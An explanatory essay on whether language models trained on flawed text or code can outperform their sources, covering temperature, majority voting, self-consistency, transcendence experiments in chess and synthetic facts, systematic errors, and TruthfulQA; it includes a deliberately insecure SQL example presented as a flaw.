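# Can a language model trained on low-quality code or text produce good output?

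## What a language model learns from mixed text, and what "quality" means

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, adjusting its internal numbers until its estimates fit what people wrote. Much of that collection is poor, such as wrong answers on forums, advertising copy, abandoned student projects and code with security holes. Yet the trained models often write better than the average page in the collection. The explanation depends on what the training procedure rewards and on what "better" means.

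### Prediction, loss and sampling

The unit of prediction is the token, a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, give the opening "I purchased a", after which *banana* is a likelier next word than *cassowary*. During training the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the probability of the token that really came next and takes its negative logarithm. The average over a text of n tokens is the loss:

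L = −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A token that had probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that had probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The program shifts the network's numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Oh and Linzen report that Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on as many as 15 trillion words. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of twelve.

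The formula has no term for truth or skill. Suppose that in some context 70% of writers put the right word next and 30% put the same wrong one. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one the rest has an average loss of 0.61. If it gives the right word 0.9, the loss rises to 0.76, and at 0.99 it reaches 1.39. Training therefore penalises a model for giving the right word a higher probability than its frequency in the data. A source here is whoever wrote a piece of the training text, and the mixture is the whole corpus, with its sources in their proportions. The model with the lowest loss reproduces the mixture in every context, including its errors.

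To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities before each draw. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 turns odds of 70 to 30 into roughly 84 to 16. Close to zero, the program picks the most likely token almost every time.

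Chatbots and coding assistants get further training after this. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often instructions with answers written by paid workers. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that this is still imitation, but of a narrower group of people, most of them not experts. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write answers that score well, rather than to imitate what people write. The model writes an answer, the answer is scored, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a second model that predicts human ratings, or from software that runs the answer and checks the result.

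### The meanings of quality

Theorists often handle quality as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of input and output. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, do so for chess, where the rule is easy to choose because games have winners. For prose and code there are several candidates:

- truth, for statements of fact;
- working order, for programs: does the code do what its specification demands?
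- security: can hostile input make the program do something that its author never intended?
- readability and maintainability: can another programmer understand the code and change it without breaking it?
- informativeness: a page of product blurbs may contain no false sentence and teach a reader nothing;
- toxicity, meaning insults, threats and the like, which can sit in a text that is accurate and well written.

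A text can pass on one of these and fail on another. The following Python function looks up e-mail addresses in a database table whose columns are id, name and email:

```python
def get(d, n):
    r = d.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + n + "'").fetchall()
    return [x[2] for x in r]
```

A test that looks up "alice" and expects Alice's address passes. But the function pastes whatever the visitor typed into the database command. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` changes the meaning of the command and receives every address in the table. This attack is called SQL injection. A harmless visitor who types O'Brien crashes the function, because the apostrophe ends the quotation early. The code is also hard to maintain, because the names `d`, `n` and `r` don't describe what they hold and `x[2]` identifies the third column only by its position. If a colleague later rebuilds the table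 with telephone numbers in that column, the function will return those instead of addresses, without raising an error.

This function passes an ordinary test suite, so a model that learned from such scores could improve steadily at writing working code without improving at all at writing secure code. "Low-quality training data" is an incomplete description unless it names the standard. For some standards, human judgment defines what counts as good. Cunningham's example is the meaning of a sentence, and readability is arguably another. A model can be more consistent than individual people on these standards, but it is hard to say how it could be better than people in general.

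### The argument for a ceiling

A simple argument implies that good output from poor text should be impossible. Training makes a model's output resemble its training text, including the mistakes. Since nothing in the procedure marks the mistakes, the output can at best match the training text. Zhang and colleagues present this as the natural first assumption about models that mimic people, and they prove a version of it. They show that an idealised model never scores above the best of its sources when it is sampled without altering its learned probabilities. In the summer of 2026, the newsletter AGI Friday still treated the belief as common enough to devote an issue to it, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*.

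Cunningham distinguishes four ways a model could be better than the people it imitates. Its error could be smaller than people's average error, the error of their averaged answers, the error of the best single person, or the error of the best person on each question. He thinks imitation can easily achieve the first three, but that the fourth is much harder. Zhang and colleagues use the third, which they call transcendence, meaning that the model scores higher on a task than every source that produced its data.

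Even on that reading the argument needs three premises that its usual statement leaves out.

It assumes that the data have one source, or one level of skill. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers train a language model on the writings of a group, not to mimic one person. A group can beat each of its members by voting, by passing a question to whoever knows the subject, or by combining what different members know. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so that each scores 60% on a test split evenly between the fields. A model that copies them faithfully scores 90% if each has written only about their own field, but 60% if both have written equally about everything. The proof by Zhang and colleagues covers only the second case, because it assumes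 that every source is equally likely to have answered any given question. They acknowledge that the result may fail without that assumption.

Faithful sampling is also an assumption, since it requires a temperature of 1 and a model that has learned the distribution exactly. Lowering the temperature makes the model favour the most common answers in the mixture, which can make the output better or worse. An imperfectly learned distribution can also push output below the level of the sources. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a post that argues against the ceiling argument, relayed a version of this worry from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Each sampled token becomes part of the context for the next. Once a chess commentary by ChatGPT has reported the capture of a queen that is still on the board, the context no longer resembles anything in a chess book,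 and later predictions build on the false report. Others in the discussion replied that a writer can notice and repair a slip, but disagreed about whether ChatGPT could. The examples come from early ChatGPT, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about current systems.

The argument also assumes that training ends with imitation. Zhang and colleagues explicitly set later training aside to isolate what imitation alone can do. The assumption is false for the products people use, which is why one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called the question of a purely predictive model "academic in 2024." Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the usual reply, that fine-tuning and human feedback are extra layers on a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction. That is a fair reason to keep studying base models, since all the later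 stages start from them. But the claimed ceiling still doesn't follow, because the argument leaves out those added layers, which use a different scoring rule.

### Two early replies

Cunningham argues against the ceiling by listing ways around it. People's answers vary, and the average of many answers has a smaller error than individual answers do on average. People also tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer to a question about water will sound like a hydrologist. Finally, a model can combine different people's knowledge into an answer that none of them had, which Cunningham calls interpolation and shows in a small linear model. Suppose w₁, w₂ and w₃ are unknown quantities. One person has observed the values of w₁+w₂+w₃ and w₁−w₂+w₃, and another has observed w₁+w₂+w₃ and w₁+w₂−w₃. Neither can work out w₁−w₂−w₃, but anyone with all three observations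 can, by adding w₁−w₂+w₃ to w₁+w₂−w₃ and subtracting w₁+w₂+w₃.

Cunningham's two remaining mechanisms are more speculative. The first is that a model might start with more accurate assumptions about the world than people do, and so find, for example, cycles in astronomical records that the observers missed. He knew of no clear case of this in a language model. The second is that a model might draw on people's tacit knowledge. People recognise persuasive text more reliably than they can write it, so training on their ratings can teach a model a standard that their own writing doesn't meet. He cites an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues in which raters preferred summaries from a model trained on human judgements to human-written ones 70% of the time, but adds that the human summarisers may not have been aiming for what the raters rewarded.

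In the essay, the same linear model does worse than people when they write down only part of what they have observed, or when they write about subjects outside their expertise. Specialisation makes the model less accurate where the people who say the most are the least accurate, as Cunningham suspects is true of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The noise mechanism also requires a model that consistently gives the average answer, whereas a base model sampled at temperature 1 reproduces the variation in people's answers. Cunningham reported finding little evidence of superhuman results from imitation, partly because many benchmarks at the time used human labels as the correct answers.

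Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that predicting a text can demand more than writing it, so prediction is not just a kind of copying. His clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The person who wrote "10403, 101, 103" only had to multiply. To predict the second number from the first, a model has to factorise, and for large primes no one knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. Similarly, scientists writing the results section of a paper only have to record what their experiment did, while a model has to predict it. AGI Friday gives another example, borrowed from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a disease they do not understand. They note that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later ran a fever. A model that reliably predicts the fever must have learned something about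 the disease that the doctors did not know.

This establishes less than it may seem to. In reply to critics, Yudkowsky narrowed the claim, saying only that imitating human text does not stop a model from becoming more capable than the text. The loss keeps falling as prediction improves past the human level, so there is always something left to learn. Several commenters objected that a real network, with limited size and data, may not learn it. Oh and Linzen review evidence that current models already predict the next word of everyday text much better than human readers do. They attribute this advantage to memory, since the models retain more facts and phrases from training and can look back over thousands of words without forgetting any. For example, a model can outperform many readers at completing "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with *Tupelo* just by recalling the fact.

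The reply is also limited because an ability that helps a model predict text may not appear in the text people sample from it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to foresee their mistakes, and who reproduces those mistakes when she plays that person. Cunningham imagines a model that has learned the motion of Venus better than any astronomer in its corpus. Asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should give the answer an astronomer would give, including any error. Given the opening "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with the true position, because the planet's actual position determined what came next in the training text. Most questions put to a chatbot are like the first prompt, in that the text that would follow them in the corpus is somebody's opinion.

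Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured a related gap. They asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who married whom or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activations whether a proposed answer was right. On average, the classifier was 40% better in relative terms at ranking right answers above wrong ones than any score based on the model's output probabilities, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though none of the model's 1,000 samples contained it. These were small models that had already been fine-tuned, and the questions tested recall, which is quite different from factorising or diagnosing a disease. Using the classifier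 to pick the best of the 1,000 samples improved accuracy by a relative 12% over the model's single likeliest answer. Gekhman and colleagues estimate that accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the samples had included the right answers.

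## How random errors in the training data average out

Averaging is the easiest to describe mathematically of the ways a model can exceed the quality of its training data. Random errors differ from source to source and follow no rule, so the wrong answers to a question scatter. The right answer can then be the most common one in a corpus even if most of the people who answered were wrong. Zhang and colleagues worked out when a model can exploit this and found that it depends on the sampling temperature.

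### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose that k sources answer questions, and let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that source i gives answer y to question x. If each source is equally likely to have answered any given question, a model that learns the corpus perfectly gives each answer its average probability:

m(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Let R(f) be the average reward that f earns on a set of test questions. Transcendence means that the model's R is greater than every R(fᵢ). This can't happen at temperature 1, because sampling from m gives the same results as picking a source at random and passing on its answer, so R(m) is the average of the sources' scores. With three sources that score 40%, 50% and 60%, the model scores 50%.

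At lower temperatures, a model can be right more often than the source it learned from. Suppose a single source knows the answer to a question with four options but guesses at random 60% of the time. She is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6/4 = 0.55, and picks each wrong option with probability 0.15. A model that has learned from many of her answers is right 55% of the time at temperature 1. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the model is right with probability 0.3025/(0.3025 + 3 × 0.0225), or 82%. At 0.25 the figure is 98%. The model is right more often than she is because her guesses were spread over all four options, while the rest of her answers were all correct.

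Zhang and colleagues define temperature in an unusual way. A network's raw outputs are scores called logits, which equal the logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant. Programs normally divide the logits by the temperature and then apply the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales the results to sum to one. This has the same effect as raising the probabilities to the power 1/T. The formula in *Transcendence* applies the softmax to the probabilities themselves, which gives different numbers for the same source:

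| Temperature | Right answers, usual rule | Right answers, softmax of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 62% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 95% |

As the temperature approaches zero, both rules put all the probability on the most likely answer. The proofs rely only on that limit, so the theorems also hold for ordinary sampling. According to the main theorem, a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the most likely answers in the mixture score better than the best source.

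Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the sources, although the winning answer only needs more probability than any other answer, not more than half. Suppose the right answer to a question is B. One source answers A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, while another answers C with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. A model that copied either source alone would always be wrong when sampled at low temperature. In an equal mixture of the two sources, B has probability 0.45 while A and C have only 0.275 each, so a model that copied the mixture would always be right at low temperature.

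Errors can be random in this sense even if each source makes the same mistake every time, as long as different sources make different mistakes. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues gave five labellers differently distorted versions of the correct rule for sorting points into ten classes. They trained a model on 10,000 points, each labelled by one of the five chosen at random. The model beat the best labeller when the distortions varied enough and the temperature was low.

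Right answers can also be quite rare in the training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and their classifier was still more than 90% accurate. If the random labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, the right label makes up 10.9% of the labels for a given digit and each wrong one 9.9%. A classifier outputs the label it gives the highest probability, so it behaves like a language model at temperature zero. Rolnick and colleagues needed more training data as the share of random labels grew, as one would expect when the right label is only slightly more common than each wrong one.

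### Chess models that outplay their sources

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess because players' ratings make it possible to compare a model with the people it imitates. They trained networks with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the text of game records, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. The games came from lichess.org, an online chess server. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They did not give the models the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

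Each model then got its own rating from 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At very low temperatures the five attempts are practically identical, so the retries can't explain why the models did best at those temperatures.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although the first model's rating is about 1450 elsewhere in the paper. The third model did not outperform the players in its training data.

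To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues went through 100 games that the model trained on the weakest players' games had played at temperature 0.001. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and had Stockfish evaluate them all. The low temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated probability of winning only from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but that increase came from relatively large gains in a few positions. This fits the way weak players lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. In one position from the paper, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every move except one rook move loses a lot of material. At temperature 1 the model still gives some probability to the losing moves, and lowering the temperature removes it.

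Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve on its sources because its data were not varied enough. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. They sampled a million games from each dataset and measured how much players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The variation was greatest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and smallest for those rated up to 1500.

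The pattern supports their explanation, but it comes from only three datasets, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. All the networks also had 50 million parameters, and a limit on how well a network of that size can play from a list of moves would explain equally well why the improvement stops near 1500.

The experiment doesn't match the theory exactly. In the theory, every source answers every question, but most chess positions are new by about move 15. The model then has no other players' moves to count and has to combine what players did in similar positions. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that it can, since the network's internal representations group positions by which side is winning.

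Zhang and colleagues also tested language models of 163 million to 7 billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the scores. They had no measure in this test of how good the writers of the training text were, so the result confirms that low temperature helps but doesn't show that the models surpassed their sources. They caution that none of their results are evidence of novel reasoning, or of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise, since lowering the temperature only removes errors.

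### Facts about an invented world

Nobody knows in advance which mistakes chess players share and which are individual. Abreu and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the errors. They started from a knowledge graph, a network in which entities such as people, countries and occupations are linked by facts. They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, but had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, replace the names with fictional ones. Their program prompted the model to name the countries first, then worked outwards through the graph, having it name each entity to suit its neighbours. The graph has about 25,000 entities, 39 types of relation and 54,500 facts, none of which a model could have learned in pretraining.

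Each simulated source has a personal copy of this graph with errors in it. For every fact, a source gets the true version with a fixed probability, called its coverage, and otherwise gets a corrupted version in which another entity of the same type replaces one of the two. A person's place of death might change to a different place, for example, but never to an occupation. (For their experiments on specialised sources, Abreu and colleagues also divided the facts into 5,000 clusters that serve as fields of expertise.)

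To produce a training paragraph, the program picks a random entity from one source's copy and writes a sentence for each fact about it, in random order. One such sentence is "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 10 million of these paragraphs. They then gave it sentences with the final name missing and counted a completion as correct only if it exactly matched the true graph.

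With 100 sources, each correct on only 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly at temperature 0. At this setting, also called greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single source, as the theory predicts.

Having 20% of the copies correct can be enough because, out of 100 copies, about 20 contain the true version of a typical fact, while the 80 corrupted versions are spread over many entities. With only five sources, each still right about 20% of the facts, two or more have the true version for just 26% of the facts. For the rest, either no source has the true version or only one does, and nothing in the data distinguishes that one from the errors. Diversity here means having many sources whose errors are independent, which is why Abreu and colleagues varied it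 by changing the number of sources.

The experiment is a cleaner test than chess because the sources' skill and the independence of their errors are known exactly, but that also makes it less like real text. As Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, and a vote can't remove an error that most of the voters make.

### Voting on answers instead of tokens

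A chess move or an invented name is only a few tokens long. In a longer answer, choosing the most likely token at every step can give a different result from a vote on the final answer. Suppose a model's solutions to a problem begin in one of four ways. Three openings have probability 0.2 each and lead to the right answer, while the fourth has probability 0.4 and leads to a wrong one. At temperature 1, the model is right 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature reduces this to 43% at 0.5 and 16% at 0.25, and with greedy decoding the model is always wrong. But if a program draws 40 complete solutions at temperature 1 and returns the most common final answer, it is right about 90% of the time.

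Wang, Wei and colleagues named this method self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They tested it on several language models without further training. Their prompts included a few worked examples so that the model would write out its reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and chose the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM model scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with self-consistency.

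In one of the problems, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find how far he cycled between them. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Both reached 25, so they counted as two votes for that answer.

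Wang and colleagues found that picking the single most probable solution from GPT-3's samples improved accuracy much less than voting over the same number of samples. They also tested whether varying the prompt could replace varying the reasoning. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 17.1% on GSM8K with greedy decoding. A vote over greedy answers to 40 reorderings of the prompt's worked examples raised this to 19.2%, while a vote over 40 sampled solutions to the same prompt raised it to 27.7%.

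Voting is hard to apply to prose and code because it needs answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two good essays rarely share a sentence, and two correct programs can differ in every line. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could extend to open-ended text if there were a good measure of whether two outputs agree.

Greedy decoding may not find the most probable text either. For example, one opening might have probability 0.6 and three equally likely continuations, so each complete text has probability 0.2. Another opening might have probability 0.4 and only one continuation, so its complete text has probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the first opening and produces a text with probability 0.2, even though the other text is twice as probable.

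Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that lowering the temperature is not equivalent to sharpening the probabilities of complete texts, which means raising them to a power and rescaling them. For example, one opening might have a probability of 0.6, split equally among three continuations, and another a probability of 0.4 with only one continuation. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the openings, which favours the first by 0.36 to 0.16. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts instead favours the second, by 0.16 to 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling, which temperature sampling does at every token and sharpening does only once.

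Karan and Du argue that, in reasoning, an opening can look good on average and still lead to many solutions that are each unlikely. Their algorithm repeatedly cuts a draft at a random point and writes a new ending. It then chooses between the old and new versions at random, favouring the more probable one. With base models of up to 7 billion parameters, the algorithm nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and beat it on some other tasks, including programming. It uses no new training data and no outside check on the answers, so the better solutions were already in the distribution that the models had learned from text. The improvement takes more computation, because the program has to generate much more text than it returns.

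However, sharpening complete texts can't replace a vote on answers. In the example with four openings, sharpening would favour the wrong solution because it is the single most probable text. Only counting final answers combines the three routes to the right answer.

### When more votes help

Choosing the most common answer among a model's samples can give the right answer even when most of the samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right in 30% of its samples. The right answer still wins if the other 70% are scattered over many different answers. The textbook also states that this method, called self-consistency, becomes steadily more accurate as the number of samples grows. That is true for questions where the right answer is the model's most common one. If a wrong answer is more common, additional samples make the vote more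 likely to select it.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. He drew 64 samples per question from two small fine-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Compared with a single sample, the vote lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Yet average accuracy over the whole set rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

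Voting among a model's answers can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, because the gains are larger than the losses. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly 20% of the time, with a wrong answer more common on each. It answers a third correctly 45% of the time, and there the right answer is the most common. If the most common of many sampled answers is chosen, accuracy falls to zero on the first two questions and rises to 100% on the third. The average rises from 28% to 33%.

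Voting also helps little when a model's samples already agree. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A single solution was right 98% of the time, and combining 15 raised that to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost. A smaller Gemini model gained only 0.4% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The study was small, with 250 questions for the smaller model, and it used a second model to choose the most consistent answer instead of a program to count votes. But the result is what one would expect when almost no random error is left to remove.

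*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the benefit of knowing in advance which questions to vote on, using mathematics problems and two models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. An ideal rule that always knew whether a vote would help would be 9% to 74% more accurate, in relative terms, than voting on every question, and would need only 23% to 30% of the computation. This is an upper bound on the benefit, because the ideal rule depends on knowing the correct answers.

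A practical substitute is to trust a vote when most of the samples agree. Wang and colleagues found that agreement was closely related to accuracy on GSM8K, but Bahuguna found no reliable relation on the harder science questions. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama, it was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least.

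## Why shared and systematic errors survive

A vote among sources fails when most of them make the same mistake. If 60% of the sources give the same wrong answer and the other 40% give the correct one, a model that has learned the mixture exactly is right 40% of the time at temperature 1, 31% of the time at 0.5, and almost never at temperatures near zero. More text from the same sources doesn't help, because it only gives the model a more accurate estimate of the same proportions.

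A systematic error can be a false statement that many people repeat or a faulty method that many people use. The database function with the SQL injection hole is an example of the second kind, since many programmers build queries that way. A faulty method gives different wrong answers to different questions, so the errors may look random. But a model can learn the method and apply it to questions that nobody in the corpus has answered.

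### Mathematics problems with contradictory solutions

Training might still favour the truth, because true statements are consistent with each other and false ones often aren't. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

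In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. A typical problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15, while a wrong one might contain a subtraction error and end with 2x + 11. In another version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

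Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that his program could have generated for a problem and calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data has a share of correct solutions of exactly 50%, because half of the training solutions to each problem are correct. The way the model divides the other half among the possible errors doesn't affect this share. A share above 50% would mean that training had favoured the correct solution beyond its frequency.

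| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pairs won, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the correct solution's share in the largest model was 59.0%, and 59.4% with a second corpus from a different generator. With a consistent false rule, no model favoured the correct solution. The shares slightly below 50% don't mean the models favoured the false rule. The false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to be more probable because their probability is a product of fewer factors. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solution's share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

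The low shares of the smaller models with random errors are harder to interpret, because small models assign some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, where the share should have been 100%, it was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest. A weak preference for correct solutions could therefore go unnoticed in the small models.

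The third column of the table shows a more common test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. It counts how often the model gives the correct one the higher probability. This test makes the preference look much stronger than it is. The average problem had 12 possible errors, and a model that can't predict which of them will appear might give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error about 0.04. The correct solution then has the higher probability in every comparison, although the model has only reproduced the frequencies.

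This splitting of the wrong half also lets low-temperature sampling pick out right answers, so the pairwise test gives some indication of what a model will write. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the test problems, against 35.5% for the one trained on false rules. But the pairwise test is a poor measure of whether training itself favours the truth.

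A consistent false rule gives only one wrong solution to each problem, so the pairwise test can't be inflated by probability being split among several wrong solutions. With such a rule, the models favored the more common solution. The smallest model gave the false rule's solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs when such solutions made up 60% of the corpus, and in 90% when they made up 80%. Random errors were much less damaging. Even with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution's share in the largest model was 36.1%, compared with the 20% that its frequency alone would give.

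### Why the compression explanation failed

The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown. A lower loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the training text. One correct rule covers thousands of solutions, but a model has to memorise random errors one by one, so the correct solutions have a shorter encoding. The encoding for a consistent false rule is about as short as for the correct one. If encoding length explained which solutions models prefer, they should be less likely to adopt a false rule the longer its description is.

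Two experiments seemed to support the prediction, but only when they compared the correct solution with one error at a time. In the first, the corpus mixed several false rules at random. The correct solution won 47% of pairs with one false rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten, but its share of the probability went from 47.9% to 47.8% and then to 38.7%. In the second, a single rule added a number from a fixed table to a product, and longer tables made the rule longer. As the table grew from one entry to 64, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one error in the corpus, but fell to 51.3% when measured against all the errors the table could produce. In both experiments, the models had spread their probability over errors they couldn't tell apart, which raised the correct solution's score on the narrower measures.

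The second experiment also produced an exception to the main result, in which a consistent error did not keep its full share. A table with one entry is a single consistent false rule because it adds the same number to every product. Yet the correct solution's share was above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% in the smallest to 55.6% in the largest. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

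A further experiment tested models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on problems they had not seen. The correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and about 50% with one false rule. In a third version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, so a model could learn which error went with which problem. The share then fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was just under 50%.

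This suggests errors survive when a model can predict them, not only when they are simple. But a share below 50% might also mean the model was less sure of the correct answer. The correct answer still had 64% to 72% of the probability when compared only with the error that the digit selected.

Krestnikov's work is a single-author preprint, almost entirely on synthetic mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial models. In his one test on Wikipedia paragraphs, he consistently replaced names in half of the training text, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models of up to 86 million parameters gave the true paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Real falsehoods may be less durable, since they can conflict with other things a model has learned. When Krestnikov added checks from other areas of mathematics to the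 problems with false rules, the models gave the correct solution the higher probability in 61% to 71% of pairs, though he ran only the pairwise test for this case.

### Popular misconceptions

In ordinary text, the closest thing to a consistent false rule is a misconception that many people share. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 made a different kind of mistake when it answered that 1,241 × 123 is 14,812 (the correct product is 152,643). It had not learned multiplication well enough, and a larger model should do better. But a model that fits the training text better is more likely to produce imitative falsehoods.

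The results matched this prediction. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The smallest model gave truthful answers to 37% of the questions, and the largest to 20%. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest model's score to 58%. A human participant scored 94%. All the models ran at temperature zero, so a lower temperature could not have helped.

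Part of the decline in truthfulness with size comes from the scoring. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" and irrelevant remarks as truthful, and small models gave more of these answers. The proportion of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14% for the smallest GPT-3 to 18% for the largest. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't allow non-answers.

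The questions were also designed to be hard for GPT-3. Lin and colleagues tested 437 of them on its largest version and kept only those it did not consistently get right. Two checks suggest that this doesn't explain the trend. Larger models were also less truthful in another family, GPT-Neo/J, which Lin and colleagues had not used to choose the questions. And when they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

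TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of the best models. Early Anthropic models became more truthful with size, at the largest sizes, after extra training to answer as if they had been asked to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that training, they became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had. Later training may not be the only cause of the reversal. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) says that *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) found that truthfulness rises again beyond a certain size. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that by 2025 the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often had the highest scores.

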